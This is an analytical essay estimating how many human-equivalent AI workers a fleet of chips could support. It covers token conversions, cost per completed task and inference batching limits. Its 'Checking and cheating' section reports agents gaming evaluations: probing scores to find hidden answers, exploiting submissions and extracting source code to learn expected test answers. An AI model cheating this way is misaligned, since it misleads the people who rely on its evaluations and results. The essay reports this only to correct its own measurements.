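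People also differ greatly in how much inner speech they have, from near-constant to none at all, according to the psychologists Nedergaard and Lupyan. In their experiments, 46 adults with little inner speech did worse on a test of verbal memory than 47 with a lot of it, and found it harder to judge rhymes. The two groups did not differ in how well they switched between tasks.

If people think in words for 23% of an eight-hour day, at 380 words a minute, they process about 56,000 tokens, and OpenAI's count rises to 340 million workers. This calculation wrongly leaves out the work done by wordless thought. By the same method, someone with no inner speech would process no tokens by thinking, so any AI would match an unlimited number of such people. An engineer may see what is wrong with a design without putting it into words, while a model has to write out its reasoning to reach the same conclusion.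 The less people think in words, the more model tokens each of their words is probably worth, which brings the number of workers back down.

Measuring thought in bits instead of words would include wordless thought. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* puts the output of human thought at about 10 bits a second. If English text carries roughly one bit per character, a token of four characters carries four bits. A person would then produce the equivalent of 2.5 tokens a second, or 72,000 in eight hours, and OpenAI's tokens would equal the output of about 260 million workers. But this estimate has the same weakness as the word counts, because a model can write a lot of text without getting closer to an answer.

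### Whether a model's token is worth a person's

There is some evidence that models use more tokens on problems that take people longer. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes a November 2025 study that found this pattern when people and reasoning models were given the same seven types of problem. Arithmetic was the easiest for both, and puzzles that required inferring a rule from colored grids were the hardest.

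*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a similar pattern for decisions about which online content to remove, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports one for choosing the best explanation of some facts. In the second study, part of the relationship arose because longer questions take longer to read, but for at least one model a clear relationship remained after the researchers corrected for question length.

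None of this establishes how many tokens correspond to an hour of human thought. If a model used ten times as many tokens on every problem, its token counts would track human time just as well, but the same chips would solve a tenth as many problems. Similarly, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing how much reasoning two open models from OpenAI could do didn't change how well their token counts tracked human effort.

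A model's reasoning setting can greatly change how many tokens it uses on the same task. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested models on simple choices and estimated that GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), turning on reasoning made one model write 21 times as many tokens on the same engineering problems. It also cut some kinds of error by a factor of three to five, but a count based on the thinking rate would be 80 million workers whether reasoning was on or off.

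More tokens don't always produce better results. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested a model that skipped its long reasoning and made several short attempts at mathematical proofs, which a program then checked. On one set of problems, this used about 190,000 tokens instead of 744,000 and solved 36% of the problems instead of 35%. The program could identify a correct proof, but most office work has no quick way to tell which of several attempts is right.

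Models can also need far fewer tokens than people, as in Epoch's example of translation. If a translator spends eight hours on a 3,000-word document, that is 240,000 tokens of work at the thinking rate, but a model that translates it directly writes only about 4,000. At 4,000 tokens a day, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would match nearly 5 billion translators, far more than anyone could employ. For software, Epoch's range implies that GPT-5 needs 3 to 33 times as many tokens as the thinking rate suggests, whereas for this translation it needs 60 times fewer. The amount of human work each token represents therefore differs by up to about 2,000-fold between the two tasks.

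### Tokens read and tokens written

Models read many more tokens than they write. When a company reports only a total, Thompson assumes that models read three tokens for every one they write, and notes that coding and other agent work involves still more reading. AI 2027 assumes equal numbers. The 10^25 FLOP a day in Epoch's calculation must cover both reading and writing, so the model may write much less than 19 trillion tokens. At Thompson's ratio, it would write about 4.8 trillion, and the number of workers would fall from 80 million to 20 million. With the equal split in AI 2027, the number would be 40 million.

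This also weakens one of Epoch's checks. Epoch compares its 19 trillion tokens a day with the roughly 32 trillion a day that Google's models processed in July 2025 (980 trillion over the month). Thompson takes "processed" to include input text, in which case Google's models generated perhaps 8 trillion tokens a day. Thompson also infers from OpenAI's statements around October 2025 that its models generated about 10 trillion tokens a day, about half of Epoch's median. Epoch's total is still the right order of magnitude, but as a count of generated tokens it is more likely to be too high than too low.

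Tokens that a model reads should count as human hours only when a person would have had to read the same text. Some of them should count, since people are paid to read as well. About 60% of the blog post's 381,000 tokens are words that the person reads or hears. A person reading at 260 words a minute would need nearly five hours to read 100,000 tokens of documentation, so a model that reads it for them may save most of a working day. But a model may also read a whole file when a person would look up one line, and each of an agent's calls starts from the text that has built up so far. Counting this text again on every call can greatly inflate the total without any more work getting done.

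### Why Epoch used both conversions

Epoch mixed the two conversions because it didn't know how many human tokens equal one GPT-5 token, and the number varies widely between tasks. A one-to-one conversion overstates how much human work a GPT-5 token does on METR's software tasks and greatly understates it on translation. Using only the software rate would assume that all work converts at the same rate as software tasks.

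This is a sensible way to express uncertainty about an unspecified mixture of work, but it makes the median hard to use. Seven million is a fair estimate if the AI workers are writing software, mainly because it lies in the middle of the software range. It is far too low for translators and too high for work that takes GPT-5 more than a million tokens per human hour. For work that GPT-5 can't do, the number of workers is zero whatever the token count. An average over these cases depends on how much weight each conversion gets, and the token data don't determine the weights.

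The thinking rate is most useful as a fallback for work on which nobody has timed people and models. Where both have done the same tasks, analysts can divide the models' tokens by the people's hours without estimating how fast people think.

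## Counting workers by the tasks they complete

Analysts can time people on a set of tasks, measure how much computation a model uses to complete the same tasks, and work out how many hours of human work the available chips could do. This method avoids comparing human and AI thoughts.

### The formula

Failed attempts use computation too, so the calculation includes the model's success rate:

computation per completed human-hour = computation per attempt ÷ (success rate × human hours per task)

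The number of workers is the computation the chips can supply in an hour divided by this amount. A METR note on measuring AI ability (2026) describes a similar ratio in money, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. Erol and colleagues proposed this ratio in 2025 and call it the cost-of-pass.

Suppose a task takes a person two hours. A model uses a million tokens on each attempt, at 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token (within Epoch AI's range for GPT-5), and succeeds half the time. Each attempt takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP, so:

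3 × 10^17 ÷ (0.5 × 2) = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per completed human-hour

Each worker would need about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At 20% utilization, OpenAI's inference fleet at the end of 2025 could run about 2.1 million such workers around the clock, which would do the work of about 6.3 million people on eight-hour days. If the model succeeded only 10% of the time, the same chips would do the work of about 1.25 million people.

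The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the model always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, trying again only wastes computation. The result then holds only if the model attempts each task once and people do the ones it fails. A person or program must also be able to tell which attempts succeeded.

### METR's tasks and RE-Bench

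Kwa and colleagues tested models on 170 tasks, mostly in software. People need 1 to 30 seconds for 66 of them and 1 minute to 30 hours for another 97, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes nine minutes. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems designed to take an expert about eight hours. The researchers recorded more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and made their own estimates of the times for 21 of the tasks. Each model tried each task about eight times.

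The cost comparison used a rate of $143.61 an hour for human time, which is the average salary of an engineer at Google's L4 grade divided by 2,000 hours. More than 80% of the models' successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as paying a person to do the same task, or less than about $14 for each hour the person would have worked.

This understates the cost of completed work because it leaves out the failed runs. Suppose a model tries 100 one-hour tasks, completes 60 at $2 each and spends $5 on each of the 40 it fails. The successful runs cost $2 per human-hour, but the total bill is $320, or $5.33 per human-hour of completed work.

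The human times are biased in the other direction, because Kwa and colleagues used only people's successful attempts to set the length of a task. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. An employer also pays for the hours spent on failed attempts, so each AI success may replace more human time than the measured task length. However, the study's pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early, so employees would probably fail less often.

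On RE-Bench, the cost of a completed task depends heavily on the success rate. *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, quotes the benchmark developers' figures for an eight-hour run, which read about 29 million tokens, wrote 499,000 and cost $123. The human experts earned $1,855 on average, so a run cost about 7% as much. Kwa and colleagues counted a run as a success if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 11% of the time and OpenAI's o3 did so 40% of the time. At $123 a run, each success would cost about $1,120 at the 11% rate (60% of the experts' pay) and $310 at the 40% rate (17%).

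### From dollars to chips

To turn such costs into a number of workers, caseymilkweed estimates that $80 of tokens does the work of 13 human hours, which is about $6 an hour. Renting an H100 from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, cost about twice that, so an hour of expert work takes about half an H100-hour. Epoch AI had estimated that there were about 4 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips at the end of 2024. If these chips did nothing else, they could do 8 million hours of human work every hour. Caseymilkweed compares this with a billion knowledge workers and concludes that the chips could replace only about 1% of them, even if AI could do all their tasks.

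The 8 million AI workers work around the clock, so they would match 24 million people on eight-hour days, or 2.4% of knowledge workers. The 13-hour figure is also doubtful. It seems to come from dividing the experts' $1,855 by Google's $143.61 an hour, but the experts worked for about eight hours. Using eight hours raises the cost to $10 per human-hour, or about 0.8 H100-hours.

The rental price makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's rented computing imply about $1.14 per H100-hour, not $12. At that price, $6 pays for more than five H100-hours, and the 4 million chips could run fewer than 800,000 workers. Part of the $6 goes to profit and other expenses, so the true number of H100-hours should be lower than five, but we can't tell how much lower from the price alone.

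Counting operations avoids this problem. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do one human-hour of software work, and 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 FLOP per human-hour. An H100 running at 16-bit precision and 20% utilization performs about 7 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour, so a human-hour of work takes 0.014 to 0.8 H100-hours. The blogger's figure of half an hour is near the top of that range. But Epoch's calculation doesn't account for failed attempts. Its combined estimate of 7 million workers is based partly on a software-based range of 2.4 to 24 million, which would fall to 1.2 to 12 million if half the attempts failed.

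### What an AI researcher costs per hour

Several groups have since reported what it costs to run AI agents on research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap, while the agents closed 97% in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, which covers both tokens and model training, according to Anthropic's summary.

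An agent-hour is an hour during which one agent runs, and the agent may do more or less in that time than a person would. Converting agent-hours to human working hours would require knowing how long people would take to close 97% of the gap, which nobody measured. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, their time cost about $16,800, so the agents got a much better result for similar money. This comparison doesn't establish how many researchers the agents were equal to.

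In a later experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. The $4 covers only inference, not the chips on which the agents trained models, so the fall from the earlier figure of $22 doesn't mean that agents became five times cheaper.

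In this experiment, 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a method for making a model safer in some way, such as by making it less prone to deception. Teams of five agents overtook the best human proposals after 6.4 hours on average. If all five agents worked that long, their inference cost about $128, while a human proposal cost up to $1,200. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

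*Athanor* (2026) separates the costs of a four-day project in which agents ran experiments on training models. Inference cost $1,074, and the 3,086 GPU-hours for the experiments cost about $10,800. The agents spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs and only 3.6%, or 15 hours, reasoning, which implies about 417 hours of sessions. Inference therefore cost about $2.60 per session hour, or about $72 per hour of reasoning. Including the experiments raises the cost per session hour to about $28.

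These agents also reread 4.5 billion tokens of stored text. At the thinking-rate method's 240,000 tokens a day, that would count as nearly 19,000 days of human work.

If every dollar of inference needs ten dollars of experiments, a fleet of chips can run only about an eleventh as many AI researchers as it could if all the chips were used for inference. People doing the same research would also need chips for experiments, so this doesn't make the AI researchers less competitive with people.

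The estimate also depends on the choice of model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared seven models on AI research and development tasks and found that GPT-5.5 used an average of 3.2 million tokens per task, while the Chinese model GLM used 29.4 million. Judging by tokens alone, GPT-5.5 would need about a ninth as much computation per task, but the models may need different amounts of computation per token, and GPT-5.5 often seemed to stop before using all its time.

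### Longer tasks

Longer tasks give an AI agent more chances to fail. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes that the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

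Kwa and colleagues found a more gradual decline. The tasks that models completed 80% of the time were 4 to 6 times shorter than those they completed half the time, whereas a constant risk would make them about 3 times shorter. The table applies both patterns to a hypothetical agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks and whose attempts cost $5 for each hour a person would need. The last two columns use the more gradual decline, with a factor of five between the two task lengths.

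| Human time for the task | Success at constant risk | Cost per completed hour | Success on the gradual curve | Cost per completed hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | $10 | 50% | $10 |
| 2 hours | 25% | $20 | 36% | $14 |
| 4 hours | 6% | $80 | 23% | $21 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | $1,280 | 14% | $35 |

On eight-hour tasks, the agent is either far too expensive to replace a person or still a bargain, depending on the curve. The gradual curve fits METR's data better, but it may be gradual partly because some long tasks are easy for models. If so, retrying the harder ones would help less than the table suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzed METR's current set of 228 tasks and found that the time a task takes humans is a good overall predictor of how hard it is for AI, though with a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

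Models may also need more computation per hour of work on longer tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord read the costs off a chart METR published. At the task lengths where they were cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 per human-hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. They cost far more on longer tasks. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3's reached $350. These are costs at a 50% success rate, so the cost per completed hour is twice as high. Ord warns that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models and that the true costs could be several times lower.

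Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a reply to this kind of argument. According to the reply, total spending per task has risen because models do longer tasks, and current leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete half the time. That share has not increased as models have improved. At Kwa and colleagues' wage, 3% is about $4.30 per human-hour, or $8.60 if the 3% excludes the cost of failed attempts. These figures are probably the better guide to ordinary use, because Ord's highest figures combine estimated prices with a level of spending at which more computation barely helped.

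But agents can still run out of useful ideas. METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spend very roughly $2,500 of labor on each 1% improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR let agents spend up to $10,000 per run, including the cost of experiments. Agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved an improvement of about 1.5%, equivalent to roughly 24 hours of human work. If it spent the whole $10,000, each equivalent hour of human work cost over $400.

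Later models may do better. In *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 consistently beat people at a lower total cost on four research tasks, with GPU time included and human time valued at $119 an hour. People did not become the cheaper choice at any point within the budgets tested. However, human scores varied widely and the tasks differed from the speedrun, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much agents improved.

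### Checking and cheating

These costs per hour leave out the time people often have to spend checking an AI's work. In Kwa and colleagues' test on METR's own code, the code's maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to assess each submission. If half the submissions are good, that is 7 minutes for every success. An agent that fixes a 5-minute problem would then waste 2 minutes of a maintainer's time, even if its computation were free. On a 20-minute problem, it would save 13 minutes.

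Supervision can cost more than inference on long projects too. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that did research for about ten weeks while a person supervised it for one to two hours a day during active periods. If those periods covered every working day, supervision took 50 to 100 hours, worth $7,500 to $15,000 at $150 an hour. The agent used tens of millions of tokens, which would cost a few hundred dollars at $10 per million.

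Automatic scoring saves this time, but agents can exploit it. Wen and colleagues' agents found some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Wen and colleagues also tried one of their agents' best ideas on a full-scale Anthropic model, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

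OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR (2026) could not settle on a measurement. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. In some tasks the model exploited its submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
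|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond reliable measurement |

METR considers none of these figures robust. For counting workers, treating cheating as failure makes the most sense, because an employer gets nothing useful from a program that passes the test without doing the task. Excluding the cheating attempts would leave out the computation they used.

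Counting cheating as success may change the cost less than it changes the time horizon. If 4 of 10 attempts succeed honestly and another 4 cheat, the success rate is 40% or 80%, depending on whether cheating counts, so the cost per completed hour differs only by a factor of two. Which tasks the model can do at all is more uncertain. If the horizon is 11 hours, an analyst would hesitate to include month-long projects in the count, but if it is 270 hours, those projects would look feasible.

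### A lower bound on the work the chips can do

If a model never completes a task, its success rate is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Analysts leave such tasks out, so their averages cover only work that suits the model. The tests also favor the model because they use work that a program can score, which is the easiest kind for developers to train models on.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as conditions that change during the task. The average score was 3.2, and each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score at least 9. If the trend held that far, a 50% success rate on tasks of average messiness would fall to about 3% at a score of 9, but no task in the set scored above 8, so this is little more than a guess.

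Epoch AI is right that counting only the tasks a model can do gives a lower bound. If the chips can do a million human hours' worth of debugging a day, the model's inability to run a meeting doesn't reduce that number. But the count must account for failed attempts and checking.

The bound also has to apply to one kind of task at a time. Suppose a human-hour of debugging takes 0.1 H100-hours, and a new model can also do scientific research at 10 H100-hours per human-hour. An equal mix of the two takes about 5 H100-hours per human-hour on average, so the same chips appear to run a fiftieth as many workers as before, even though they can still do just as much debugging.

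## How memory, batching and speed limit the number of copies

The estimates so far allow for wasted hardware with a single utilization figure, often around 20%. But utilization depends on how much text each copy must keep in memory, how many copies the chips serve together and how fast each copy must run. Depending on these choices, the same chips could run hundreds of millions of copies or fewer than half a million.

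### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first stage, called prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and save the intermediate results that open sessions keep in memory. Engineers call this store the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it contains. In the second stage, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it.

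In both stages, the chips move data from memory to the processors and do arithmetic on it. During prefill, they load each parameter once and use it on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time. During decode, they load each parameter again for every token and use it for only one multiplication and one addition. The processors finish almost immediately and wait for more data, so memory bandwidth usually limits how fast the model can write.

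*How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example with a small network on an A100, the Nvidia chip before the H100. For a single input, loading the parameters takes 330 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6, so the chip uses about 0.5% of its arithmetic capacity. With 256 inputs processed together, the chip still loads the parameters only once. Moving data then takes about 350 microseconds and arithmetic about 400, so the chip does 256 times as much work in about 20% more time.

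Serving requests together in this way is called batching. Its gains in practice are smaller than in the example. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests in which raising the number of simultaneous requests sixfold, from 8 to 48, cut the cost per token 2.6-fold.

Requests in a batch share the parameters, but each has its own KV cache, which the chips must read in full to generate each token. Erdil (2025) calculates in *Inference economics of language models* that Mistral Large 2 stores about 360 kilobytes per token of context. A context of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 36 gigabytes, and two such caches would nearly fill an H100's memory. At that length, reading the caches takes longer than reading the parameters once a batch has more than seven requests, so larger batches bring little further gain.

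Newer designs compress the cache. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, stores about 35 kilobytes per token, so the same context would take 3.5 gigabytes. This design choice alone can make a tenfold difference between models in the number of long-running AI workers that fit on a chip.

### A rack of 72 chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest, could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The chips come in racks of 72. A GB200 rack can perform 720 × 10^15 4-bit operations a second and read 576 terabytes a second from memory.

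Suppose each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The work on a batch then consists of:

- **Arithmetic for reading:** about 1 millisecond per request. Applying the active parameters to 8,000 tokens takes 0.7 milliseconds, and comparing the tokens with each other takes most of the rest.
- **Arithmetic for writing:** 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds per request.
- **Loading the parameters:** 0.87 seconds for the whole batch. The parameters fill 500 gigabytes, which takes 0.87 milliseconds to load, and the chips load them 1,000 times to write 1,000 tokens.
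- **Reading the KV caches:** about 0.5 milliseconds per request. Each cache is about 300 megabytes, and the chips read it 1,000 times.

Epoch AI's figures for writing time are inconsistent. It gives 0.3 milliseconds per step, but recomputing the figure shows that this is the time for the whole 1,000-token answer. When it adds up the stages, it uses 0.5 milliseconds instead.

The chips can do arithmetic and move data at the same time. While they write answers for one batch, the idle processors can start reading the prompts of the next, a technique called chunked prefill. The total time is then roughly whichever is larger, all the arithmetic or all the data movement. At 0.5 milliseconds for writing, these are:

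- arithmetic: 1.5 milliseconds × requests
- data movement: 870 milliseconds + 0.5 milliseconds × requests

The two are equal at about 870 requests. With 0.3 milliseconds for writing, they would be equal at about 1,090. The table uses the higher figure for arithmetic.

| Requests in the batch | Time to finish the batch | Tokens a second, whole rack | Tokens a second, each request |
|---|---|---|---|
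| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 seconds | 374,000 | 936 |
| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 667,000 | 767 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 seconds | 667,000 | 133 |
| 19,000 | 28.5 seconds | 667,000 | 35 |

Up to 870 simultaneous requests, adding one barely slows the others, because they all share the loading of the parameters. Beyond that, the processors are fully busy, so adding requests slows each one and leaves total output unchanged. A rack could therefore run 870 fast copies or 19,000 slow ones with the same total output.

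With longer contexts, it takes fewer simultaneous requests to keep the processors fully busy, because the arithmetic for comparing tokens with each other grows with the square of the context length. Epoch AI finds that, at 25,000 tokens of input, batching more requests stops helping at about 130. Extending the simple calculation above to this length gives 180 to 200. The difference may arise because Epoch's fuller calculation accounts for some of this arithmetic not fully overlapping with other work.

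Memory size limits the number of copies less than memory bandwidth does. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, which leaves room for about 43,000 caches at 8,000 tokens of input, or about 2,900 at 128,000 tokens.

Another technique, speculative decoding, lets the chips load the parameters fewer times. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. According to Epoch AI, this can triple writing speed at a given batch size and raise total output 1.6- to 2-fold. It helps only while data movement is the limit, so it lowers the batch size at which larger batches stop bringing gains.

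### What real chips achieve

The formula does not account for communication between chips or inefficient software. To correct for these, Epoch AI compared the formula's predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, a public set of speed tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The predictions were about five times too high on average, but closer for runs with high output.

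The best fit assumed that the chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and lose another 5 milliseconds on each token. With these corrections, the estimate for a GB200 rack falls from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The largest tests of these models used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the lower figure is still an extrapolation.

The corrections also change the best batch size. Loading the parameters and waiting out the 5-millisecond delays now take about 7.9 seconds for a 1,000-token answer, instead of 0.87. With the corrected values and no speculative decoding, the simple formula gives a batch size of more than 10,000 requests, instead of 870, before larger batches stop bringing gains. Each request would then run at roughly 35 tokens a second. Speculative decoding would lower that batch size. The figure of 870 assumes an ideal machine,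 so real operators may need much larger batches to keep their chips busy.

Epoch AI applied the corrected model to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips in 48,000 racks. Together they had roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The first two columns of the table show the results. The third column is the output divided by 35 tokens a second, which Epoch considers about the slowest speed users accept. The last column is the output divided by the thinking rate of 8.4 tokens a second.

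| Input per request | Output tokens a second | Simultaneous streams at 35 tokens a second | People thinking continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 2.4 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 710 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 60 million |

Neither of the last two columns is a count of human-level workers, because a stream is a single call in progress, not a lasting worker. The number of streams also depends on the chosen speed, so requiring 70 tokens a second instead of 35 would at least halve it.

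The last column doesn't depend on the speed of each stream, but it assumes that a token from Kimi K2.6 does as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 7 million digital workers in effect treated 11 GPT-5 tokens as one human token. At that rate, the range of 60 million to 2.4 billion people falls to between 5 million and 220 million. Even these would count as workers only for tasks the model can do. Kimi K2.6 scores close to GPT-5 on Epoch's capabilities index.

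### Which context length fits a worker

The choice of row changes the count 40-fold. The calculation treats every request as new, so in the bottom row the chips read all 128,000 tokens from the beginning to write 1,000. This makes the bottom row less realistic than it may seem for an AI doing a lasting job, which needs a lot of information, such as the files it is working on and what it has already tried.

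By the same steps as before, that reading takes about 85 milliseconds of arithmetic per request at the rack's full rated speed. Moving the request's cache during writing takes only about 8 milliseconds. The total in the bottom row is therefore low mainly because reading takes so long, although memory bandwidth is often the limit when models write.

Agents can avoid most of this reading by keeping the KV cache from one call to the next. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) describes a test based on recorded sessions of Claude Code and Codex. The median input was 140,000 tokens, and in the median case up to 99.2% of the input could come from the cache, leaving as few as about 1,100 new tokens to read.

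If the requests in the bottom row reused their caches to the same extent, the chips could write about 1.3 billion tokens a second, nearly three times as many. This rough figure uses Epoch AI's corrected values, a speed of 35 tokens a second and no speculative decoding. It corresponds to about 38 million streams, or 160 million people thinking continuously. Reading the caches while writing tokens would then be the main limit, so the chips could run more copies of a model with a smaller cache.

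The gain depends on keeping the caches through the waits between calls.

### Fewer, faster copies

When work doesn't divide easily, an operator may prefer fewer, faster copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates that 1,000 future chips could run either 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 fast ones, based on the chips' memory and bandwidth. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and moves 720 terabytes a second. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes.

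In the slow setting, each chip runs the model for 440 copies, whose caches fill another 11 terabytes. The chip reads all 16 terabytes to produce one token for each copy, so each copy gets 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens a second.

In the fast setting, the 1,000 chips form 100 groups of ten. Each group shares one set of parameters and serves only ten copies. It reads only about 5.3 terabytes for each token and has ten times the bandwidth, so each copy gets about 1,350 tokens a second.

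The forecast's number of slow copies depends on an unstated assumption about cache compression. Fitting 440 caches into 11 terabytes leaves 25 gigabytes for each, and each holds an average of 20,000 tokens. Given the model's stated dimensions, a cache of that many tokens would take about 250 gigabytes, even at 4 bits per number, so the forecast's count requires roughly tenfold compression. Recent models compress their caches enough to make this plausible, but without it the chips would hold only 44,000 slow copies.

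The forecast's arithmetic also implies that copies could run faster, up to a point, without lowering total output. If a group of ten chips served 440 copies instead of ten, it would read 16 terabytes at 7,200 terabytes a second, giving each copy 450 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips would then run 44,000 copies at ten times the slow speed. But this works only if communication between the ten chips takes no time, which AI 2027 assumes for its fast setting.

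### Steinhardt's rule

Steinhardt worked out how far an operator could speed up a model by dividing it among more chips. A model mostly multiplies its inputs by large tables of parameters. An operator can cut each table into square blocks and give each chip one block. If the blocks are too small, the chips spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic.

Suppose the chips are only just fully busy, and the operator halves both the side of each block and the batch size. Each chip now does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, so it finishes in a quarter of the time, at half its former utilization. The model writes four times as fast, but it uses four times as many chips and serves half as many requests, so each chip supports an eighth as many copies.

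Steinhardt finds that making each copy k² times as fast generally cuts total output by a factor of k, so the number of copies falls by a factor of k³. He forecasts that 1.8 million copies could work at five times human speed in 2030. With k = 5, the same chips could instead run 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed, but would do a fifth as much work in total.

The rule stops working when fixed delays become important. Every multiplication has a delay, or latency, of about 1.5 microseconds, however small the blocks are. Steinhardt estimates that a model like Chinchilla, with 160 multiplications in a row, would take about 0.7 milliseconds per token on a cluster of A100s. The delays account for 0.24 milliseconds of that, so further splitting could make the model at most about three times faster.

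### Where latency stops the gains

Erdil finds a tighter limit, because the delay grows as an operator adds chips. The chips have to combine their results several times in each of the model's layers, and this takes longer when more chips take part. Beyond some number of chips, adding another makes the model slower, regardless of budget.

Erdil's model gives these maximum speeds on H100s, with speculative decoding:

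| Model | Maximum tokens a second per request | H100s needed | Multiple of the thinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 | 26 |
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 24 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 48 | 15 |
| GPT-4, as reported | 106 | 460 | 13 |

A speed of 125 times human thought is about 1,050 tokens a second, which none of these models could reach on H100s. Doubling the memory bandwidth would make a model only about 26% faster because, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, speed rises roughly with the cube root of bandwidth.

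Getting close to the maximum speed also greatly reduces output per chip. In a setup that Erdil considers efficient, 54 H100s serve 247 requests to DeepSeek-V3 at 116 tokens a second each. At the maximum speed, 14 H100s serve a single request at 215 tokens a second. Each request is less than twice as fast, but output per chip falls about 35-fold. Under Steinhardt's rule, it would fall by only 27%.

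Measurements on newer chips show a similar pattern over a wider range. In one configuration Shan and colleagues report, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut output per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. Under Steinhardt's rule, a tenfold increase in speed should reduce output about threefold, but here output fell about 30-fold. The number of copies per chip fell about 300-fold.

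Better software can raise the maximum speed. Chips normally run a model as thousands of small programs, one after another, and starting and stopping them takes time. A system called TileRT combines them into one program that keeps running. In Shan and colleagues' tests with 8,000-token prompts, TileRT generated 340 tokens a second on eight Blackwell chips, compared with 181 for the best conventional system. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the speed would have been about 1,500 tokens a second, so there may be room for improvement.

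TileRT serves only one request at a time on each set of eight chips. If all 3.4 million chips in Epoch's estimate ran this way, they would support about 425,000 copies, each at 40 times the human thinking rate. That equals about 17 million people thinking continuously, whereas the same chips matched 2.4 billion people in the slow setting. The two figures come from different models, though both are large mixtures of experts, and the 17 million figure doesn't account for the chips needed to read prompts.

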